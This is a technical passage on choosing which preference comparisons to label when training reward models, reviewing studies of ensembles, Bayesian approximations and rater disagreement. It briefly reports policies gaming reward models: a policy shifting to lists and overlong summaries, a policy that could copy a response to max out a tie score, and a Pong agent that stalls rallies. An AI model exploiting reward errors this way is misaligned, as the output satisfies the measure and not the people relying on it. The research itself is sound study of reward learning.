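Suppose the reward depends on two features, and the responses in every labelled pair differ only in the first. Training on these labels moves the first weight of every head towards a similar value. The usual penalty would shrink every second weight to zero, so the heads would agree about a new prompt whose responses differ in the second feature. If the penalty instead ties the weights to their starting values, the second weights stay at, say, 0.8, −1.1 and 0.3. The heads then disagree about the new prompt until someone labels a pair like it. But the size of this disagreement depends on the starting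 values the developer chose, and doubling them would double it without any change in the data.

### The Kalman-filter method

Bayesian methods maintain a probability distribution over reward models and update it as labels arrive. Developers can sample any number of models from this distribution. Computing it exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers approximate it. One approximation is dropout, which Mehta and colleagues used. Another is the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of a single trained network.

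Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity here is the network's weights, and each human comparison is a measurement. A normal distribution over 5,000 weights would need a covariance matrix with 25 million entries. To avoid this, the method first trains one network on a small set of labels and records how the weights move. From that record it extracts 200 directions and considers only networks of the form

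$$\theta(z) = Az + \theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the trained network, $A$ contains the directions and $z$ has 200 entries. The covariance matrix for $z$ has only 40,000 entries.

Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of $z$. For a new comparison, let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability of the answer "A", $g$ the gradient of that probability with respect to $z$, and $v$ the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. Leaving out the noise that the filter can add between labels, the standard update is

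$$k = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top \Sigma g + v}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + k\,(y-\hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - k\,g^\top \Sigma$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. With a single direction, $\Sigma = 1$, $g = 0.25$, $v = 0.25$ and $\hat p = 0.5$, a vote for A raises the mean by 0.4 and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8. The information matrix from the linear case would give the same variance, so the filter applies much the same measure of uncertainty to a neural network, restricted to 200 directions.

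Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 synthetically labelled comparisons for each. The learner chose which two recordings of behaviour to compare, usually by mutual information. The method predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than an ensemble of five networks, dropout and two other Bayesian approximations. It drew 100 models while the ensemble had five, but it still did best when every method used five. It also trained about five times as fast as the ensemble, mainly because it updates on each new label without going back over the old ones. However, the better reward models made little difference to the policies trained on them, which performed similarly across all the active methods.

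These networks were tiny compared with language models, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the main tests, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method will work for much larger reward models. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it is a poor match for annotators with conflicting preferences. None of the methods did well on labels from a crowd of real people. Every model the filter can draw lies in a 200-dimensional slice of parameter space that passes through one trained network, so drawing more samples will not find a very different network that fits the data equally well.

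### What agreement in a sample can show

Suppose that 5% of the equally plausible models in the consistent set prefer response B in some context and the rest prefer A. The probability that ten independent draws all prefer A is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A ten-member ensemble would therefore give this context a binary disagreement of 0 about 60% of the time, when the correct value is 1. A five-member ensemble would make this error 77% of the time, and reducing the rate to 5% would take 59 members. If ten independently drawn models agree, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of all the consistent models dissent.

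A learner that asks a person only when its models disagree would then skip the question. Scores based on averages, such as vote entropy and expected loss, depend less on a 5% minority unless that minority has a very large margin, but they also have sampling error. If the models' reward differences follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five members has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance. When a developer ranks thousands of prompts by such estimates, many of the top prompts will be there partly by chance.

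Assuming independent draws is also optimistic. Suppose that whether a reward model scores B higher depends only on pretraining, and that 5% of pretraining runs lead to reward models that do. If ten reward models start from the same pretrained model, there is then a 95% chance that none of them scores B higher, the same as for a single reward model.

### Gleave and Irving's negative result

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was an early test of using ensembles to choose which comparisons to label when fine-tuning a language model. A similar method from 2017 had needed fewer labels in around three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested, which gave reason to expect success.

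Each member of the ensemble started as a copy of a pretrained language model. Its final layer was replaced with a random one that outputs a reward, and the whole network was then fine-tuned. To bootstrap the data, each comparison was randomly given a weight of either 0 or 2 for each member. The main model had 417 million parameters. The data were about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, but the learner could see the labels of only 4,096. It picked each of these from 16 random candidates. Each candidate was an existing pair of summaries for a particular post, so the learner chose the context and the pair together.

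Gleave and Irving compared four rules:

- pick at random
- pick the comparison whose predicted preference is closest to 50%
- draw one member at random and pick the comparison with the highest reward under that member
- pick the comparison with the highest variance in the members' predicted preferences

None of the last three did significantly better than random selection over five training seeds. The same was true with a budget of 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

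They then checked whether the variance among ensemble members was a good guide to error. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels it generated. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from this model's and compared that error with the variance. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when they put the comparisons in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

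The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. For instance, summaries that the models preferred with 70% confidence won about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore estimate its overall error rate accurately and still be poor at identifying which of its predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They thought fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but that this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested training several smaller language models from scratch, or building uncertainty into pretraining.

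The weak correlation may not fully explain why selection failed. If variance and error were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.36, the highest-variance comparison out of 16 would have an error about two thirds of a standard deviation above average, so selection should have helped somewhat. Perhaps the comparisons with large errors were not the ones the model learned most from. Gleave and Irving also acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as summarisation.

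### Varying the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues could test the explanation about pretraining because they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which produced the 25 reward models described earlier, so they could compare pairs that shared a pretrained model with pairs that did not. The table gives the share of prompts for which two reward models picked the same response out of 16, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance.

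| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

In every row, models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed agreed more often than models with different pretraining seeds, as Gleave and Irving's explanation predicts. The gap was smaller for the larger models, mostly because those with the same pretraining seed agreed less often.

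The extra variety also made the ensembles better at picking good responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the choice with an ordinary summary. The larger model rated the choice higher 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for five with different pretraining seeds. They did not use the ensembles to choose what people should label, so the experiment supports Gleave and Irving's diagnosis but does not show that the remedy would have made Gleave and Irving's active learning work.

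Different pretraining seeds did not remove the errors that all the members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%. Training against each of three of its five members alone had the same effect. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries also doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.

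The human labels gave no clear reason to favour lists, so the consistent set probably also contained reward models that gave lists no extra reward. If so, training kept producing one kind of consistent model and missing another. The case of long summaries is less clear, because raters did slightly prefer longer ones, and the models may have learned this real tendency and extended it much too far.

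### Shared errors in later work

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), any error that all the evaluators share shifts their average without creating disagreement. Suppose B is truly better than A by 1, but every member overrates A by 2. Every member then puts A ahead by 1, so the average is still wrong, and the variance is zero, which gives no sign of the error.

Partly shared errors limit what a developer gains by adding members. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for equally accurate evaluators whose errors all have the same correlation $\eta$ with one another. For the accuracy of a combined judgement, $m$ of them are worth

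$$\frac{m}{1+\eta(m-1)}$$

independent ones. That number can never exceed $1/\eta$.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations among language models that judge responses. Two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If every pair in an ensemble had a correlation of 0.37, ten members would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and adding more members could never raise that number above 2.7. The effect of choosing judges from different model families varied between datasets, so this was not a reliable fix.

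Experiments outside reward modelling have found similar results. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a network that predicts a robot's movements and whose five heads share a large trunk. Replacing it with five fully separate networks roughly halved the ratio of actual error to the ensemble's spread. The test used few trajectories, and even the separate networks did not give a reliable error range.

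Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied next-word prediction across many families of models. They split a model's avoidable error into a part that averaging several models removes, which shows up as disagreement, and a part that remains after averaging, which does not:

$$\text{average member's error} = \text{disagreement} + \text{ensemble's error}$$

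Disagreement and the remaining error both shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. According to the fitted curves, making models ten times larger reduces disagreement by about 17% to 37% and the remaining error by about 32% to 53%. Ensembles should therefore reveal a larger share of the error in bigger models, which is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's results with small ones. However, disagreement falls predictably as ensemble members share more of their training before they separate. Reward models fine-tuned from one finished language model separate very late, so this trend probably helps them much less.

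### Ten reward models and one question about Superman

Reward models that share pretraining can still disagree. In a July 2024 talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan described training ten reward models on a standard preference dataset and having them score the same answer to a question about who created Superman. The answer correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, yet the ten scores varied widely. All ten models had the same training settings and number of passes through the data, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a later paper from the same project that includes this example. Gopalan offered several possible reasons for the variation: preference data are scarce relative to the size of the models, training is random, and people may not have a consistent reward function.

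The example is limited because ten scores for a single response could differ only by constants that preference data do not determine, in which case the models would make the same choices. Gopalan added that such variation is common across a large test set, but the constants can differ from prompt to prompt, so raw scores alone cannot show that the models would choose different responses.

The demonstration does not contradict Gleave and Irving, who asked whether disagreement is larger where the models are wrong. If the scores from ten models vary as much on easy questions as on hard ones, their disagreement does not help find errors, however large it is.

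### Hypothesis space batch cutting

Wrong labels are also a problem for small ensembles. Under the strict definition of the version space, one wrong label permanently removes the true reward. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep a set of reward models for robot tasks and remove models only after a whole batch of answers.

The learner samples 16 neural networks from the current set and generates pairs of movements. If $n_+$ networks prefer one movement and $n_-$ the other, the disagreement score for the pair is

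$$\frac{4\,n_+ n_-}{16^2}$$

The score is 0 when all 16 networks agree and 1 when they split evenly. It is twice the probability that two networks drawn at random, with replacement, disagree. The learner asks about a pair only if the score is above 0.75, which requires at least 5 networks in the minority. A 12-to-4 split scores exactly 0.75, and an 11-to-5 split scores 0.86. This rule is much stricter than binary disagreement and is designed to exclude pairs on which only a small minority dissents.

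Each network gets one vote for every label it matches in a batch of ten. The strict rule would keep only networks with ten votes. If the developer expects at most two wrong labels per batch, the method keeps every network with at least eight. As long as that limit holds, the true reward stays in the set because it matches all the correct labels, and the developer doesn't have to identify the wrong ones.

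The guarantee depends on every batch staying within the limit of two wrong answers. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten exceeds that limit 32% of the time. Over ten batches, the true reward would remain in the set only about 2% of the time. Allowing four wrong answers per batch would raise this to 72%, but it would also keep more bad models and require more questions.

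In simulations where some labels were wrong, the method did much better than a baseline built on PEBBLE, an earlier way of learning rewards from preferences. On a walking task where the true reward led to a score of 473, the method scored 459 with perfect labels and 417 when 30% were wrong. The baseline fell from 444 to 277. Much of this robustness appears to come from the cautious removal rule, since performance dropped sharply when Xie and colleagues set the allowance for wrong labels to zero. In a separate test with correct labels, asking only about contested pairs sped up learning.

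The 16 networks are only a sample of the full set of consistent models. After each batch, the method discards networks that fall outside that set and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the remaining ones. The copies will tend to vote alike, so 16 votes may represent far fewer independent models.

### Making members differ on purpose

If the members are too similar, a developer could reward disagreement directly during training. But by the equation from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, this improves the ensemble's predictions only if disagreement rises by more than the average member's error. Suppose the average member's error is 0.50 and the disagreement is 0.05, so the ensemble's error is 0.45. If training for diversity raises the disagreement to 0.12 and the average member's error to 0.56, disagreement more than doubles but the ensemble's error falls only to 0.44.

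When developers use disagreement to choose what to label, the new disagreement may come from models that fit the existing labels badly. Such a model lies outside the consistent set, so its disagreement with the other members is no reason to ask a person for a label. Developers can catch these models by applying the same tolerance to every member. In the earlier example where 73 of 100 people preferred A, a model that predicts 50% has a total penalty 11 above the minimum, well over the tolerance of 2.

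A reward model could match every existing label and still give almost random rewards on new prompts. A head with very large random starting values might behave this way. Including it in the ensemble would make nearly every unfamiliar prompt look uncertain, even easy ones. Because it fits the existing labels, excluding it requires judging which reward functions are plausible.

Varying the pretraining is more likely to be useful, because each model is still trained to fit the same data as well as possible. It is also the most expensive option, and few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. For cheaper ensembles, a developer can label a random sample of prompts and check whether the models make more mistakes where they disagree more. If they don't, increasing the disagreement only adds noise to the choice of what to label next.

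## Measurement studies: what disagreement reveals about errors and disputed questions

To check whether reward models make more mistakes where they disagree more, a researcher needs comparisons with known answers. Formenti and colleagues ran this check on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answer each prompt. They replaced the dataset's labels with judgments from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so "error" means differing from that model's judgment, not a person's.

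Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models from the same small language model, each on about 10,000 comparisons from prompts not used to train the other four. On 37,614 pairs from 6,315 new prompts, the ensemble's average prediction disagreed with the oracle 24.3% of the time. They then sorted the pairs by the variance of the predicted preferences and split them into ten equal groups. The ensemble matched the oracle on 92.0% of pairs in the group with the least variance and 59.4% in the group with the most, and accuracy fell from each group to the next.

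Studies often summarize such results with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Formenti and colleagues compared variance with two other scores: how close the average prediction is to a tie, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for these predictions is the same quantity as mutual information.

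| Score | AUROC | Error rate in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predicted preferences | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Closeness of the average to a tie | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.654 | 39.7% |

Disagreement therefore helps find errors, but only moderately. The tenth of pairs with the highest variance contains about 1,530 of the ensemble's 9,155 errors, compared with about 915 in a random tenth. The other 83% of the errors are in pairs with lower variance, including pairs where the models make the same mistake and hardly disagree.

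The five models also differ from a sample of the consistent set because each fits only its own fifth of the training data and might contradict many of the labels that the other four learned from. Some of the measured disagreement would probably disappear if every model trained on all the data.

### Finding errors and choosing labels

Closeness to a tie was the best error detector, but part of its success follows almost automatically from calibration. A well-calibrated model that predicts a 52% preference is wrong 48% of the time. The 47.5% error rate in the top tenth is about what any calibrated ensemble would have if its predictions there were near 50%.

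Predictions near 50% can come from a lack of data or from an oracle that only slightly prefers one response, in which case an "error" may only reflect chance in the oracle's verdict. The test used a single verdict per pair, so it cannot separate the two cases. Gleave and Irving's experiment is a reason for caution, because choosing the comparisons with predictions closest to 50% did no better than choosing at random.

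The problem becomes extreme when a policy searches for high-scoring pairs. Formenti and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded for producing near-ties could copy the first response. Every model would then predict exactly 50%, which gets the highest possible score, but the pair would be useless. Copying would score zero under variance or the Jensen-Shannon divergence because the models would all agree.

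Searching for variance found more errors, but a smaller share of the high-variance pairs were wrong. After training, 33.7% of the pairs generated by the two policies described earlier had variance above a threshold that only 10% of ordinary pairs exceed. Pairs that were both above the threshold and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all generated pairs. But the error rate among pairs above the threshold fell from roughly 44% to 29.7%. That drop may matter more to a developer than the rise in errors found, because labeling a pair costs far more than generating one.

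The errors that a search finds could still matter more than ordinary ones, because a policy in training might exploit the same weaknesses. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the pairs they found, so their study doesn't show whether correcting these errors makes the models more robust.

### Which ways of measuring uncertainty work best

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same footing:

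- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change every layer of the network
- a policy trained by DPO, with 20 random dropout patterns
- a single linear head on frozen features, with uncertainty measured as a length, as in Das and colleagues' experiments

The paper trains each method on three preference datasets and tests it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. Each method gives every response a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which together form an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap.

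The main score rewards a method for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong. Let $w$ be the share of correct predictions, $CT$ the share that are confident and correct, and $CF$ the share that are confident and wrong. Then

$$RS = \frac{CT}{w+0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w)+0.2w}$$

Suppose a method gets 80 of 100 comparisons right. If it is confident in 50 of its correct predictions and 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.46. If it is confident in 50 correct predictions and 15 mistakes, it scores 0.18. If it is confident in all 100 predictions, it scores 0.40.

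*RewardUQ* uses calibration earlier, when choosing the settings for each method. It first rejects any settings whose predicted probabilities miss the observed frequencies by more than 5 percentage points on average, or whose upper and lower bounds miss by more than 1 point. It then picks the highest-scoring of the remaining settings.

The linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model had a larger effect than the method. Both methods that use frozen features scored much higher when the underlying network was already a reward model. When it was a general-purpose language model, they scored lower than the adapters and the dropout method, which adjust the network itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

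This advice may not suit a developer who is choosing what to label, because heads that share one finished reward model may be more accurate on a benchmark and still agree on the errors that a new label could correct. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out tests of active learning and of policies trained on the rewards, so it does not show which method would choose the most useful labels.

The definition of confidence is also stricter than requiring every head to prefer the same response. Suppose three heads give response A rewards of 1, 3 and 5, and response B rewards of 0, 2 and 4. Every head prefers A by exactly 1. With $\beta = 2$, the value that *RewardUQ* uses for heads, the intervals run from −1 to 7 for A and from −2 to 6 for B. They overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident. Intervals for the reward difference would avoid this problem.

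### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard tool for telling whether a high score comes from ignorance or a dispute is the earlier formula for mutual information, rearranged so that the entropy of the average prediction equals mean member entropy (the aleatoric part) plus mutual information (the epistemic part). *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same decomposition to choose which questions about cause and effect to ask experts, favouring those on which the candidate models make confident but conflicting predictions.

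In an ideal case the decomposition does what it promises. Suppose people split 50/50 on one kind of comparison and 95/5 on another, and each model in an ensemble has learned from its own 100 labels of each kind. The approximate scores would be:

| Score | People split 50/50 | People split 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predicted preferences | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Variance of reward difference | 0.04 | 0.21 |
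| Mutual information | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Mean member entropy | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The models have learned equally much about comparisons that divide people and comparisons on which people nearly agree, and mutual information is the same for both. However, the variance of predicted preferences is five times as high where people are divided, because a share near 50% is harder to estimate precisely. The variance of the reward difference is five times as high where people nearly agree, because the logistic curve is flat there. A developer who ranks comparisons by either variance therefore favours one kind even though there is no more to learn from it.

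However, the example gives each model 100 labels that are known to be of the same kind. Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, which cannot show whether people are split. The model has to infer a split from comparisons that it treats as similar, so the result depends on the model as much as on the people.

Errors in this inference can go either way. A very flexible network can memorise the winner of every labelled pair and predict it with near certainty, even if the raters chose at random, which makes the mean member entropy too low. On a new prompt, the networks may then disagree because each fitted different accidents in the labels, so human disagreement shows up as mutual information. A model that is too rigid produces the opposite error. If all raters want long answers to technical questions and short answers to casual ones, a model that cannot distinguish the two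 kinds of question will predict 50% throughout, and questions with clear answers will look disputed.

Research on images that were each labelled by many people suggests that the separation is only partial. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an ensemble on photographs of facial expressions. The aleatoric part of its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement among the human labellers, but the correlation for the epistemic part was nearly as high, at 0.586. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement, and only a modest improvement from using several models. People disagreed about some of the images on which all the models agreed.

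In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric estimate correlated more strongly with human ambiguity when the model trained on labels that recorded human disagreement (0.785) than when it did not (0.523). None of these three studies used preference data, but their results make it hard to trust an aleatoric estimate that comes from one label per comparison.

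### How often people disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two preference datasets previously published with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where they had only slight preferences.

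The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing several causes per dispute. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other acted like one, so raters who read the request differently were in effect judging different tasks. Factual errors and broken outputs, which a more careful rater might resolve, contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

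Standard reward models did not detect these disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority votes in MultiPref and measured the probability it assigned to its chosen response on held-out pairs. The average was 79% where the raters agreed on a winner, 80% where they were divided, and 66% where most raters called the pair a tie. A prediction near 50% therefore indicated that the responses were about equally good, not that people disagreed about them.

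Using the same predictions to pick out disputed pairs gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49 across both datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority didn't help. Models that predict a distribution of judgements for each response did better, and the two designs that Zhang and colleagues proposed scored 0.58 to 0.65. These tests used single models, so they do not show whether an ensemble's disagreement would have found the disputed pairs.

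### Rewards with a spread

One of those designs gives each response both an average reward and a spread, which represents how much people differ about it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone cannot determine the spread. If $r$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation, the model predicts

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2+s(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

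where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every average and every spread leaves the fraction unchanged. An average difference of 1 with spreads of 0.71 predicts an 84% preference, and so does a difference of 2 with spreads of 1.41.

Fang and colleagues consider one multiplier for the whole model. But raters compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier without changing the fit to any label. The data therefore do not determine whether people differ more about the responses to one prompt than about the responses to another. If we rank prompts by learned spread to choose what to label, the ranking could reflect little more than the network's inductive biases.

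The proposed remedy is to also ask whether each individual response exceeds a low standard of quality and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Models trained on MultiPref with these extra labels reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 72% for a Bradley-Terry model and 73% for a model with a spread but no extra labels. On a second benchmark, two of the models with extra labels were slightly less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model.

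The extra labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge. A single judge's verdict can fix the scale of the rewards, but it gives no direct information about how much people differ. Fang and colleagues also mainly tested accuracy, calibration and the quality of the responses the models selected. The gains are therefore better evidence that the extra labels improve a reward model than that the learned spread matches how much people actually disagree.

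### What forced choices cannot reveal

Even unlimited comparisons would leave an important question open. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study labels from anonymous raters who each have to pick one of two responses. They prove that such labels determine the overall preference and nothing else about the source of the disagreement. The earlier example, in which 73 of 100 people preferred response A, could arise in at least three ways:

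| What produces the split | Share picking A | Same person changes their answer | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 73% of the time | 73% | 39% | 0% |
| 73% always pick A and 27% always pick B | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 46% always pick A and the rest have no preference and guess | 73% | 27% | 54% |

In every row, two different people disagree 39% of the time. No reward model, ensemble or decomposition can distinguish these rows using only the votes. As labels accumulate, the models in an ensemble would converge on 73% and their mutual information would fall to zero, but the cause of the split would remain unknown.

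Two changes to the questions would reveal it. The first is to ask some people the same question twice. Write $\tau$ for the variance between people in their average answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

For the two fixed camps, the left-hand side is 39% minus 0%, so $\tau$ is 0.79. If everyone is equally inconsistent, $\tau$ is zero. The second change is to let people decline to choose, which directly measures how many have no preference. Repeats alone can't distinguish a group of people who all guess from a group whose preferences waver.

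Asking a rater the same question twice works only if the second answer is independent of the first. A rater who remembers a guess and repeats it will appear to have a firm opinion. The method also needs far more answers per question than developers normally collect. The paper's proven guarantee requires about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,000 repeated pairs to classify one question in its simulation with 95% confidence. The simulation used 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 of each additional type, all synthetic. With three to five raters per pair, a developer would have to pool answers from similar questions, and would again have to decide which questions are similar.

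Raters can also differ in reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models how closely each person's choices follow a common reward, and allows for people who tend to pick the worse response. It estimates reliability and reward together, which requires information about the raters.

### From pairs to prompts

Nearly all of these results concern pairs of responses. Formenti and colleagues' test set has about six pairs per prompt, and the AUROC treats each pair separately. An ensemble could get a good AUROC by detecting errors in how the models rank the third- and fourth-best responses, which would not help a developer find prompts where the models rank the wrong response first.

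Zhang and colleagues scored whole prompts, but to find disputes rather than errors. They collected responses from five leading language models to each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. One of their own models predicted how likely raters were to give each response extreme scores, and they averaged these predictions to score the prompt. Of the 50 highest-scoring prompts, 21 involved a dispute about whether the model should comply or refuse, and another eight were unclear. This is promising, but without the same count for low-scoring prompts, it is hard to say how much the score helped find such prompts.

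### What a high score justifies

Collecting one more label for a pair is reasonable when the models make confident but conflicting predictions, but not when each predicts a probability near 50%. A filter like AERO's can remove the second kind of pair automatically, but it relies on the models' estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which may be wrong.

A developer can test that estimate by sending a small sample of high-scoring pairs to several raters. Five raters will be unanimous 59% of the time if 90% of people prefer one response, but only 6% of the time if people are evenly split. If few verdicts in the sample are unanimous, choosing pairs by score spends the budget on ties and disputes. It is then worth paying for repeated questions and an option to decline, at least for the most common kinds of prompt.

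The remedy depends on the cause. If raters read the prompt in different ways, as with the database server, the developer can clarify the rating instructions or teach the model to ask the user what they meant. If most raters decline to choose, either response is acceptable. If raters consistently split into the same opposing groups, the prompt has no single answer for a reward model to learn. More labels would only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view, and the developer has to decide whether the language model should follow the majority, adapt to the user or present both views.

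## Experiments that choose which prompts to label from a pool

To test whether a score reduces the number of labels needed, a researcher has to collect the same number of labels twice, once for comparisons selected using the score and once for comparisons picked at random. Researchers have run such experiments on simulated robots, video games and, more recently, language models. In some, they could use the score to select only the pair of responses, while in others they used it to select the prompt as well. Most of the labels came from software.

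### Robots and video games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by having people compare clips of one or two seconds. They fitted three reward models to different random samples of the comparisons. For every comparison they wanted, they drew ten candidate pairs of clips, then asked people to compare the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, so choosing a pair meant choosing both context and behaviour.

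Hired contractors supplied most of the labels in the main experiments, but the test of the selection rule used synthetic labels computed from the true reward. The test used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, and compared the rule with choosing pairs at random. On some tasks, selecting by variance made the agent worse. Christiano and colleagues called the rule "a crude approximation" and thought that a better one would estimate how valuable each answer would be. Gleave and Irving had hoped that selecting by variance would carry over to language models.

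The same paper found that a reward model did poorly when it learned only from clips recorded early in training, which show only the situations that an unskilled agent reaches. In Pong, such a reward model sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, describes how this problem can sustain itself. Suppose an unlabelled situation has a true reward of 10 but the reward model predicts 0, while a familiar situation has a reward of 5. The policy learns to stay in the familiar situation, so clips of the better one never enter the pool and no selection rule can pick them. *DERAIL* conjectures that this is why results varied so much between runs. Its suggested remedies include training the policy more slowly and giving it a bonus for visiting unusual situations.

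Ensemble disagreement became a common way to choose comparisons in later control research, but it has not always beaten random choice. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 comparisons for a maze task, and each method could use 15 labels. With the six sets pooled, random choice scored 122.5 and ensemble disagreement 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Three other uncertainty measures scored 104 to 107. When each person's labels were used separately, random choice did slightly better.

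The paper attributes this to the small pools, since choosing by disagreement consistently beat choosing at random when there were far more comparisons to choose from. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If disagreement scores follow a normal distribution, the top 15 out of 100 average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 15 out of 10,000 average 3.3.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, chooses comparisons at random by default. Picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave a modest gain in a control task. The amount of behaviour each question covered had a much larger effect.

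### Redundancy in batches

People label in parallel, so a language model developer sends them hundreds of comparisons at a time. The developer can choose these by scoring every candidate and sending the highest-scoring ones. However, each score measures the value of one label on its own, and similar comparisons tend to have similar scores, so many of the chosen comparisons can be redundant.

In the example with four reward models, context 3 had a mutual information of 0.20, because three models mildly preferred A and the fourth strongly preferred B. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of this comparison. Their scores add up to 2.0, but their labels can provide at most 0.56 in total, because they can only distinguish the fourth model from the other three, not those three from each other. The first label provides 0.20, the second 0.14 and the third 0.08.

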